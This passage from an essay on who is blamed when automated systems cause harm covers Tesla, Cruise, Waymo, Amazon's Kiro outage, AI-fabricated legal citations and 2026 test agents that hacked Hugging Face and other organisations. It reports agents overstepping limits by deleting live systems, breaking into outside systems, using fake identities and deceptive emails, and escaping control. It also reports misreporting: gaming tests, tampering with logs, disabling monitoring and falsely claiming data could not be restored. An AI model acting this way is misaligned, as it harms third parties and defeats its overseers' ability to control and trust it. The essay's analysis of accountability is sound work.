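McGee admitted that he had been distracted and settled separately with the victims' side, according to Fortune (2025). The plaintiffs argued that Tesla shared the fault because it had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and left out three safeguards:

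- a limit on the roads where drivers could use Autopilot;
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla object that these features were not standard in 2019 and that no car of that year would have prevented the crash. They stress that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's own controls. They also argue that broader automatic braking could make cars stop for nonexistent hazards and cause rear-end collisions.

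Their best point is the one about the accelerator, because it casts doubt on whether a better Autopilot would have stopped the car. It is weaker against the first safeguard, since a driver who could not turn on Autopilot on that road would have had less reason to look away. That is similar to the argument in the Aziz Riad case.

On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67 percent of the fault on McGee and 33 percent on Tesla. It also awarded punitive damages, which are meant to punish and not to compensate. For these it had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, explains Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). The amounts work out as follows:

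| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million |
| Total compensation | $129 million |
| McGee's share (67 percent) | $86.43 million |
| Tesla's share (33 percent) | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla alone | $200 million |
| **Total owed by Tesla** | **$242.57 million** |

Tesla bore a third of the fault but about three-quarters of the full $329 million, because the jury imposed punitive damages only on the company. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) concludes that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may no longer work with juries. That seems too strong, because the strategy still saved Tesla $86 million in compensation.

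The trial also showed that a company that controls a car's records has an opportunity to withhold those that count against it. An independent expert recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist, and the judge later sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Records can clear either party, though. In Katy, investigators' evidence about the accelerator supported Tesla's account and contradicted the driver's. Hanson Bridgett notes that the court also criticised the plaintiffs for taking statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, out of context.

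### Tesla's appeal

Before the trial, Tesla rejected an offer to settle for $60 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026). The attorneys general argue that excessive awards discourage useful inventions.

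The states want punitive damages capped at three times compensatory damages. Tesla has also pointed to a pre-trial agreement that it says imposes such a cap, according to Electrek (2026). The effect depends on which compensation the court counts:

- **Tesla's share only:** three times $42.57 million is $127.71 million. Tesla would owe about $170 million in all.
- **The full compensation:** three times $129 million is $387 million. The $200 million award is already below that, so nothing would change.

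The states ask for the first method. Even then, Tesla would owe nearly three times what it could have settled for. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driving systems failed in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

In September 2025, Tesla settled two other California suits over 2019 crashes before juries could decide them. Settlements like these let victims recover money without a public finding on who was at fault.

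### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The human driver fled. The taxi struck her and stopped, then started to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

A human had caused the first collision, so Cruise had someone to blame. But the taxi pulled over on its own, and Cruise's early public account left that out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said Cruise showed it video of the first stop but not of the dragging, which the DMV learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video.

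Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to show regulators the full video but internet problems had interrupted it. The staff did not mention the dragging, although more than 100 employees knew of it by then. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no evidence that leaders had intended to deceive them. Cruise later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

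The consequences had different grounds:

| Date | Consequence | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits | Both unsafe cars and misrepresented safety information |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software | The dragging |
| November 2023 | Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, resigned | No formal finding |
| December 2023 | Cruise dismissed nine managers | The crash and the company's response |
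| 2024 | California's Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500 | Withheld information |
| September 2024 | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) imposed a $1.5 million penalty | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine to defer prosecution | A false report |

The three fines total about $2.1 million, and all were for what Cruise told officials or left out. No authority is known to have fined it for hitting or dragging the woman. She received compensation through a settlement, which news outlets put at between $8 million and $12 million.

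The dismissals are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The people Cruise dismissed included its chief operating officer, chief legal officer and head of government affairs. The last two were responsible for dealing with officials and had not designed the software. But Cruise also dismissed staff who worked on safety, so it did not treat the affair purely as a failure of disclosure.

Unlike Rumsfeld, Hajizadeh and McKenzie, Vogt resigned after telling employees that he took responsibility for the company's situation. A chief executive who has lost the owner's confidence is probably easier to replace than a minister or general with political protection. General Motors was also losing large sums on Cruise while the taxis stood idle, and in December 2024 it stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing the cost and growing competition. The loss of the permits therefore probably hurt Cruise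 much more than the fines.

### Driverless cars and traffic tickets

The lack of a driver to hold responsible is clearest in minor offences. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless taxi run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, after it made an illegal U-turn. They could not write a ticket because California's traffic law assumed a human driver.

A state law that took effect on 1 July 2026 lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company when its car breaks a traffic rule. The company must report the notice to the DMV. The law sets no fine for each notice, so an offence may cost a company less than it would cost a human driver. The notices mainly serve as a record that the DMV can consult when deciding whether to restrict a fleet or suspend a permit. Unlike the faults in the McCain's touch screens, which went unreported, these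 notices could make it harder for anyone to claim later that they weren't warned.

More serious incidents in 2025 and 2026 led mainly to investigations and software changes. NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025 after reports that Waymo taxis had passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 such violations, some after Waymo had updated its software. Waymo issued a recall that December to change the software again.

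In January 2026 a Waymo taxi in Santa Monica, California, hit a student, who reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 28 January. The NTSB also began an investigation and made Waymo a party to it, which lets the company supply facts and is not an accusation. Waymo is not known to have lost a permit or dismissed an executive over any of these incidents.

### The missing driver or the cover-up

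Two facts could each explain why blame rose so high at Cruise. The car had no driver, so officials had nobody below the company to punish for the way the taxi behaved, and Cruise had misled those officials. Comparing Cruise with the other companies helps to separate the two explanations.

| Company | Driver in the car | Known concealment | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Yes | No | Driver convicted; company lost permission to test in Arizona |
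| Tesla, Benavides | Yes | Yes, of crash data | Damages and a court sanction against the company |
| Cruise, 2023 | No | Yes | Permits suspended; executives gone; fines |
| Waymo, 2025–26 | No | No | Investigations and a recall |

Waymo's case is the strongest evidence that a company's leaders don't lose their jobs just because a car had no driver. The comparison is imperfect because the student in Santa Monica had only minor injuries, while the woman in San Francisco nearly died. A closer test would be a crash in which a driverless car badly hurt someone through its own error and the company immediately told regulators everything.

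The DMV's responses to two Cruise crashes in 2023 offer another comparison. In August, after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while officials investigated. In October, after learning of the dragging and concluding that Cruise had misrepresented it, the DMV suspended the company's permits. The dragging was also a worse failure than the August collision, so the misrepresentation cannot fully explain the harsher response. The fines are easier to interpret because officials imposed them expressly for false or missing information.

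The absence of a driver also removes the person who would otherwise have been assigned much of the fault. Hanson Bridgett makes this point about driverless trucks, which have no human driver to take two-thirds of the blame as McGee did. If the Benavides jury had awarded the same sums with no driver to share them, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensation as well as the $200 million in punitive damages, and the cap that the states want would have made no difference.

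The most likely explanation is that Cruise was held responsible for the crash because the car had no driver, while the concealment gave grounds for fines and contributed to its leaders losing their jobs. That would also explain why few individuals faced consequences for the crash itself, since it is much easier to show that a manager knew about the dragging and failed to report it than to show which engineer should have foreseen a pedestrian trapped under a car.

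## AI tools that failed in an employee's hands

Cruise had no driver to blame, but most AI tools used at work have an identifiable user. In December 2025, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, was using a coding agent when one of the company's services went down. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error". Judges have also mostly blamed the lawyers when AI tools invented court citations, and there are enough of these cases to count.

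### The Kiro outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon launched in July 2025 for its own engineers and for paying customers. The Financial Times first reported an outage involving Kiro in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. By their account, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes in mid-December, and the agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". The resulting outage lasted 13 hours and affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers in mainland China use to track their cloud spending.

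Amazon replied that the cause was "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It stressed that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the problem. The newspaper had also reported an earlier AWS outage involving another Amazon tool, and Amazon called that claim "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the earlier incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the dispute was about where it occurred.

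### Inherited permissions

The two accounts of December mostly agree on the facts and differ over what to call the cause. In a cloud system, a "role" is a set of permissions that determines what its holder may do. An agent can inherit these permissions as follows:

1. An engineer signs in with a role that allows certain actions, such as changing or deleting a live system.
2. The engineer starts the agent, which acts under the same role.
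3. The access controls check whether the role permits each action, but not whether a person or an agent chose it.
4. If the role permits deletion, the agent can delete the system, unless it has to ask for approval first.

Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, as they normally would. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and that this was "not an AI autonomy issue". The spokesperson added that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts.

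By the newspaper's account, Kiro chose to delete the system. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have deleted it too, but that doesn't show that the agent played no part. A company can give its engineers broad permissions partly because it expects them not to delete a whole live system to fix one problem. Once an agent inherits those permissions, the company is relying on the agent's judgement as well.

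"User error" also doesn't specify who made the error. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have set up the role. Whoever did would correspond to the head of IT in the hospital example, not the clerk. Amazon has not said publicly whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned off the request for approval. It wrote an internal review of the outage, but The Stack notes that only about one such review a year becomes a full public account.

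### Targets, safeguards and discipline

Amazon had been pressing its engineers to use Kiro. In November 2025 two senior vice presidents, Peter DeSantis and Dave Treadwell, signed a memo that made it the company's recommended coding tool, according to The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). The memo also said that Amazon did not plan to support additional tools from other companies. Amazon later relaxed this policy after staff kept asking for rival products (Tangermann, *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*). The company wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and tracked whether they did. It also had an internal leaderboard that ranked employees by how much they used AI, which it has since closed. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated on the leaderboard after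 managers said they weren't using AI enough.

Senior managers had asked for the agent to be used, which makes it harder to treat its use in December as the engineer's own choice, though this doesn't show that the engineer was trying to meet a target.

After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems and gave staff more training. The Decoder comments that adding these safeguards only afterwards fits poorly with the claim of simple user error. The outage could still have been caused by a user error that a second reviewer would have caught. But by requiring review, AWS in effect conceded that it could have prevented the outage.

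Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times reported that anyone was disciplined, and AWS's usual practice makes it unlikely. AWS's guidance for customers, *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis*, recommends that incident reviews avoid blame and aim "to prevent future incidents, not to penalize individuals". It also lists ending the analysis at human error as a common mistake. In *Everyone’s Fault, Nobody’s Fault*, a newsletter by an AWS engineer, codevev writes that the company's internal reviews name nobody and refer only to "the engineer". Amazon's public statement resembles a moral crumple zone in that it protected the technology's reputation at the operator's expense, but the operator stayed anonymous and, as far as is known, kept the job.

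### Bad advice from an old wiki

Amazon used the same explanation a few weeks later, after several outages on its shopping site. In a March 2026 statement, it said only one had involved an AI tool, which had drawn inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki. An engineer followed the advice. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a "user error" do more damage than it should have.

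The engineer's part was clearer in March than in the Kiro outage in December, when the agent carried out the deletion itself. In March the tool only gave advice, and a person acted on it. Amazon used the same label for both incidents. In its March statement, it did at least admit a weakness in its systems.

However, an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting at which managers discussed the outages, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The Financial Times saw both versions, and a later Fortune article reports that CNBC also learned of the deletion. The change might have been a correction, if further checks showed that AI had played little part. But the executive who ran the meeting oversaw the company's e-commerce infrastructure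 and was apparently Treadwell, who had signed the memo promoting Kiro. If so, the review had the same weakness as the Vincennes inquiry, in which the investigator worked for a command that was itself involved.

### An apology to a customer

Replit, a company that sells a coding agent, responded very differently to a similar failure. In July 2025 its agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, who was trying out the product. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones, and started work on a mode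 that would let the agent plan without changing anything.

Masad could have blamed Lemkin for letting an experimental tool work on real data, but that would have warned other customers that they might be blamed too. Lemkin was also free to describe the failure publicly under his own name, whereas Amazon's employees spoke to reporters anonymously. Both factors would make a vendor more willing to accept blame from a customer than from an employee.

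Another explanation, from Corey Quinn's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026), is that Amazon was protecting its AI products in particular. Quinn, a consultant who advises companies on their AWS bills, says that AWS normally admits its failures and does it well, yet Amazon published two rebuttals in three weeks once reporters mentioned AI. He accuses Amazon of cutting staff, pushing AI on those who remain, and then blaming them for not supervising it.

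AWS has been willing to blame its own software, which supports Quinn. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour outage in October 2025. But that outage disrupted many customers' services, including Alexa and Fortnite, so it also fits the idea that vendors are more candid when customers are affected. Amazon may also simply have been answering reports it considered wrong. It says the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims about the March outages.

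A few incidents at two companies aren't enough to show which explanation is right. Replit also gave up little by apologizing, since it issued one refund and did some engineering work that the product needed anyway. A vendor might be less willing to apologize if accepting blame meant paying for a customer's lost business.

### Invented citations

A much larger sample comes from the courts. Language models sometimes invent legal cases or misdescribe real ones, and some lawyers and litigants have put the results in court filings without checking them. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin collects decisions in which a court found or implied that this had happened. NPR (2025) reported 206 cases in July 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) gives a total of 2,203 as of October 2026, including 1,264 from that year.

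The database, Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, counts decisions and not sanctions, so an entry may record only a warning. Vaquill, a legal data company, downloaded it on 12 October 2026 and counted the American entries:

| American entries | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 1,492 |
| Involving people who represented themselves | 885 |
| Involving a lawyer | 587 |
| Lawyer entries that record a professional sanction | 116 |
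| Lawyer entries that record a sum to pay | 158 |
| Lawyer entries that record $5,000 or more to pay | 69 |

The median sum was $3,000. Between 27 and 47 percent of the lawyer entries record a professional sanction or an order to pay; the figure is a range because some lawyers may have received both. Courts therefore often imposed neither, even when they could identify the user. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) calls sanctions "reactive and unevenly applied" but notes that courts have increased them after lighter measures failed to deter others.

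### Signers, partners, firms and toolmakers

The database doesn't record who within a law firm was penalised. Pfefferkorn looked up the lawyers in 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 for *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* Of the 129 firms and public bodies involved, 65 were solo practices and another 51 had no more than 25 lawyers. A lawyer working alone is the user, the manager and the deployer, so there is nobody more senior in the firm to blame.

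The cases with several lawyers are more informative:

| Ruling | Who was penalised | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, June 2023 | Two lawyers and their firm | $5,000, owed jointly |
| *Lacey v. State Farm*, May 2025 | Two firms, but no individual lawyer | About $31,000 |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, July 2025 | Three lawyers, but not their firm | Reprimand, removal from the case, referral to the bar |
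| *Lnu v. Blanche*, June 2026 | The lawyers and their firm | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court; two years of certifications by the firm |
| Delaware federal court | Two of three lawyers | $3,000 sanctions |

The judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* came closest to punishing a supervisor. One partner had added citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's draft, and the judge sanctioned both that partner and the head of their practice group, who had let the filing go out under his name without checking it. In the Delaware case, the judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules but spared the local counsel. He had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The practice group head and the local counsel had both relied on colleagues, and the judges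 may have treated them differently because the local counsel had much less time to check.

Managers have formal duties too. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, which *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) summarises, requires lawyers to verify what AI produces and supervise how others use it, and requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI. In most of these rulings, though, courts penalised people for what they had filed, not for having a poor policy.

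The heaviest penalties often followed dishonesty or a failure to correct the mistake. The largest sum in Vaquill's count, $110,204, came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which an Oregon court found that lawyers had covered up fake cases by deleting them while keeping the legal claims they supported. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, in February 2026, an appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said a more forthcoming response would probably have led to a lighter sanction. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reported that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, noting that the lawyer had given them the "runaround". Cruise was likewise fined for what it told officials, not for the crash.

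Blaming a subordinate can also backfire. In 2023 a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended Zachariah Crabill, a lawyer who had noticed false citations before a hearing, said nothing, and then falsely blamed an intern.

None of these rulings penalised the maker of an AI tool. A judge who finds a false citation can discipline the lawyers who filed it, but the toolmaker signed nothing and is not a party to the case. Courts often don't establish which tool was involved. Of the 587 American lawyer entries, 466 list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". In *Farris*, an April 2026 appeal, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI product made for lawyers, but the court did not blame its seller. It held that the risk remained "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

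The user can also lose a job. A federal prosecutor in North Carolina said he was resigning over fabricated quotations in an AI-produced brief, according to Bloomberg's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*.

### Could the user have checked?

The case for blaming lawyers is strong because they had both the time and the duty to check. A Patriot operator had about a minute to decide whether a radar track was real, but a lawyer can look up a case at any point before filing. The duty is also older than AI, and as Pfefferkorn puts it, "the buck stops with the attorney" who signs. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that a judge who wrote that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse" fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

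The argument is weaker for people who represent themselves, and they account for most of the American entries. *Who Checks the Citations?* points out that these litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases.

Lawyers can reply that a tool saves little work if they have to check every answer. Pfefferkorn holds lawyers responsible, but also warns that such tools could become "a source of unnecessary extra work" and argues that vendors must not oversell them. Demir cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools produced invented material on 17 to 33 percent of queries, even though some were marketed as free of it. That evaluation covered older products, but in October 2026 a federal court was still dealing with filings whose author had copied claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

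This reply is a poor excuse for citing a case that doesn't exist, because that error is quick to catch. Suppose a brief cites 30 cases. Confirming that they exist might take a minute per case, or half an hour in all, which is little compared with the hours of research saved. The reply is a better excuse for misreading a real case. Reading each case closely enough to confirm that it supports the argument might take 15 minutes, or seven and a half hours in all, and could use up most of the saving. Courts increasingly see such misreadings. In 933 of the 2,203 matters, about 42 percent, someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support.

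Automated checks could make citations easier to verify. Demir gave six language models passages from court opinions and asked them to pick what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, the right answer was missing and the correct choice was "none of these". The models still picked a wrong answer in 38 to 86 percent of those items, though Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so they might do better at stronger settings. Demir halved the best model's wrong citations by accepting its answer only when a second, much cheaper model agreed. As such checks spread, it will be harder to excuse lawyers who skip them and vendors who leave them out.

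Coding agents are a harder case because an agent that deletes a live system can cause an outage immediately, whereas a false citation does no harm until a lawyer files it. The user can prevent the deletion only if the agent has to ask first, which doesn't help when the agent runs with no user present. AWS's mandatory peer review gives a second engineer a chance to check the change, though it slows the work somewhat. It also gives the company another person to blame if that engineer approves a harmful change.

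## AI agents that broke into other companies' systems

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. Amazon could blame the Kiro outage on the engineer using the agent, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no outside user to blame. In July, about 700 agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and software. Anthropic then found that its models had entered three organisations' systems since April. Officials have put their questions to OpenAI's chief executive, but as of 5 December 2026 neither company is known to have disciplined anyone for how it ran the tests, and no authority is known to have imposed a penalty.

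### From disclosure to lawsuits

- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach five days earlier.
- **27 July:** Hugging Face wanted complete records of the agents' activity and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither, reported Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*.
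- **30 July:** Anthropic disclosed its three incidents after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.
- **4 August:** The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models from both companies had tried to compromise real people and organisations during its own tests. On the same day, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*.
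- **September:** Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI.
- **29 September:** Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI.
- **30 September:** The senator's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue" AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.
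- **16 November:** Bonta sued OpenAI on behalf of California.

The Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of Alabama and Montana also opened inquiries. In its subpoena, Alabama asked whether OpenAI's safety controls had violated consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.

Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (July 2026). Prosecutors could still bring charges, since they don't need a victim's permission, but Hugging Face had the clearest claim for damages. LASST had to argue that it could sue because it had diverted staff and money to deal with the hack. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST asked for a court order against further break-ins and no damages.

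### The people who ran the tests

OpenAI trained the models, deployed them and gave them their tasks, so it occupied every level of the hierarchy. In a hospital's case, the hospital, its software supplier and its clerk would share those levels.

| Level | Who | Attention so far | Known penalty for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | OpenAI staff who launched and monitored the tests | Descriptions of their decisions, without names | None |
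| Manager | Altman and other OpenAI leaders | A senator's letter and an invitation to testify | None |
| Developer and deployer | OpenAI | Two lawsuits, federal and state investigations | None |
| Developer and deployer | Anthropic | Press coverage of its disclosure | None |
| Contractor | The outside firm that set up Anthropic's tests | Anthropic's account of a "misunderstanding" | None |

The only OpenAI employees known to have lost their jobs around this time worked on safety. The company dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak had also been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

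OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not link the dismissals to the attack. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's phrase "breach of trust". Korbak said the company told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the stated reason was access to an executive's email, and that the company had granted this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when asked. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the three allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outside researchers, which OpenAI denies.

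Outsiders can't settle this dispute because OpenAI has not published the details of the alleged violations. On either account, the dismissals were not a penalty for the attack. They could make it harder to find out who was responsible for it. The three said in a joint letter that they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access. Employees who share that fear may tell auditors less.

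### The firms that set up the tests

Anthropic placed part of the fault outside the company. It said a "misunderstanding" with the firm that built its test environments had given the models internet access, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*. One model broke into a company with the same name as its fictional target and stole several hundred rows of data. Another uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and a security company that downloaded it had its credentials stolen.

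The outside firm was apparently Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reported that Irregular had also found a case in which an OpenAI model broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. An anonymous source told Axios that the test environments had internet access to make the results realistic, but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. In Anthropic's account, by contrast, the internet access was itself the mistake. If the source is right, the fault lay in the agreement between the companies, and both contributed to it.

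Neither customer is known to have dropped Irregular or demanded compensation. Anthropic reviewed the incidents jointly with the firm, and OpenAI began writing a paper with it on how to contain models during tests. The Navy likewise kept Northrop Grumman after the McCain collision. Irregular's knowledge of the tests made it a useful partner in the review. But if it had set up the tests that failed, it also had a stake in the review's conclusions, much as the Vincennes investigator did.

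The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the models internet access, switched off filters meant to block harmful hacking, and not told the models to stay off the internet, so it could not blame a misunderstanding. It recorded 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute helped GitHub clean up and began building tighter network controls. No British official is known to have faced discipline or an outside investigation. Anthropic called for a broader conversation about safe testing and said it looked forward to working with the institute.

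### The dispute over "rogue" agents

OpenAI describes the problem as "misaligned model activity", meaning that agents acted against the company's instructions or goals. In Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, four critics object that such language hides decisions made by people. They use OpenAI's own disclosures to list what its staff saw and did:

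| Date | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Did not shut the agents down |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the research network | Advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | An alert that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system | Made partial fixes, then resumed the tests |
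| 19–20 July | Another alert, then confirmation that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face | Began shutting the research models down on 23 July |

The attack took place from 10 to 13 July, days after the tests resumed. OpenAI found the last active version of a model still running on 29 July, 64 days after the first warning.

The California Attorney General's Office makes the same argument in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. Senator Hawley called the leadership's decisions "reckless" in his September letter to Altman (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI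 over Hugging Face breach*). But he also asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue", so officials who blame management sometimes use the word too.

Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, joined a coalition that said the incident showed OpenAI had failed to test and deploy its technology responsibly. His office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as one that OpenAI had "released", although the company was still testing it. The difference matters for blame because customers may misuse a released model, but OpenAI controlled everything about this test.

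Researchers who study the models think the agents' behaviour needs its own explanation. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Senate hearing that the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. He called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that effort. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety organisation Apollo Research, described similar behaviour in other models as "scheming", meaning that a model knowingly deceives people while pursuing a different goal.

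Anthropic's incidents support the researchers on one point. The company said that only the newest model it tested stopped after recognising that its target was real, and that even this model went further than it should have. Models given the same kind of faulty environment therefore behaved differently, which management decisions about the environment would not explain. But Anthropic also trained the models, so the difference still traces back to its own choices.

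The two explanations lead to different judgements of the staff who missed the attack. If agents tamper with logs, staff are easier to excuse for not noticing them. But concealment does not excuse the decisions of 27 June and 7 July, because the monitoring had worked both times and staff had an alert. Nguyen and colleagues go too far when they write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents in internal use had been able to disable monitoring. Better management might have prevented many of these cases, but that remains to be shown.

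The investigators' remit also drew attention to the agents' actions more than to OpenAI's. METR wrote its report with another research group, Redwood Research, and they state that it did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Most of the Chinook inquiries were similarly narrow. A detailed account of what 700 agents did is valuable, but it cannot establish which manager should have stopped them.

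### Why hacking law fits badly

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the attack, the result would read like an indictment containing "the defendant's own confession of guilt". American prosecutors can charge a company over crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, because the employee's intent can count as the company's. But the law does not treat an AI agent as having criminal intent, so prosecutors have to find a human who had it.

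The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers access to a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised, explains Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Suppose a company starts a test on Monday and its agents break into a bank's server on Wednesday:

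1. If staff learn of the break-in on Friday, no human knew about it when it happened, and a charge would probably fail.
2. If a manager sees the break-in on Wednesday and lets the test continue, the manager knows that the access is unauthorised, and a charge becomes much more plausible.
3. If staff learn on Friday, but the company's agents had broken into other servers in earlier tests, lawyers disagree. The staff knew that a break-in was likely, but not that this one was under way.

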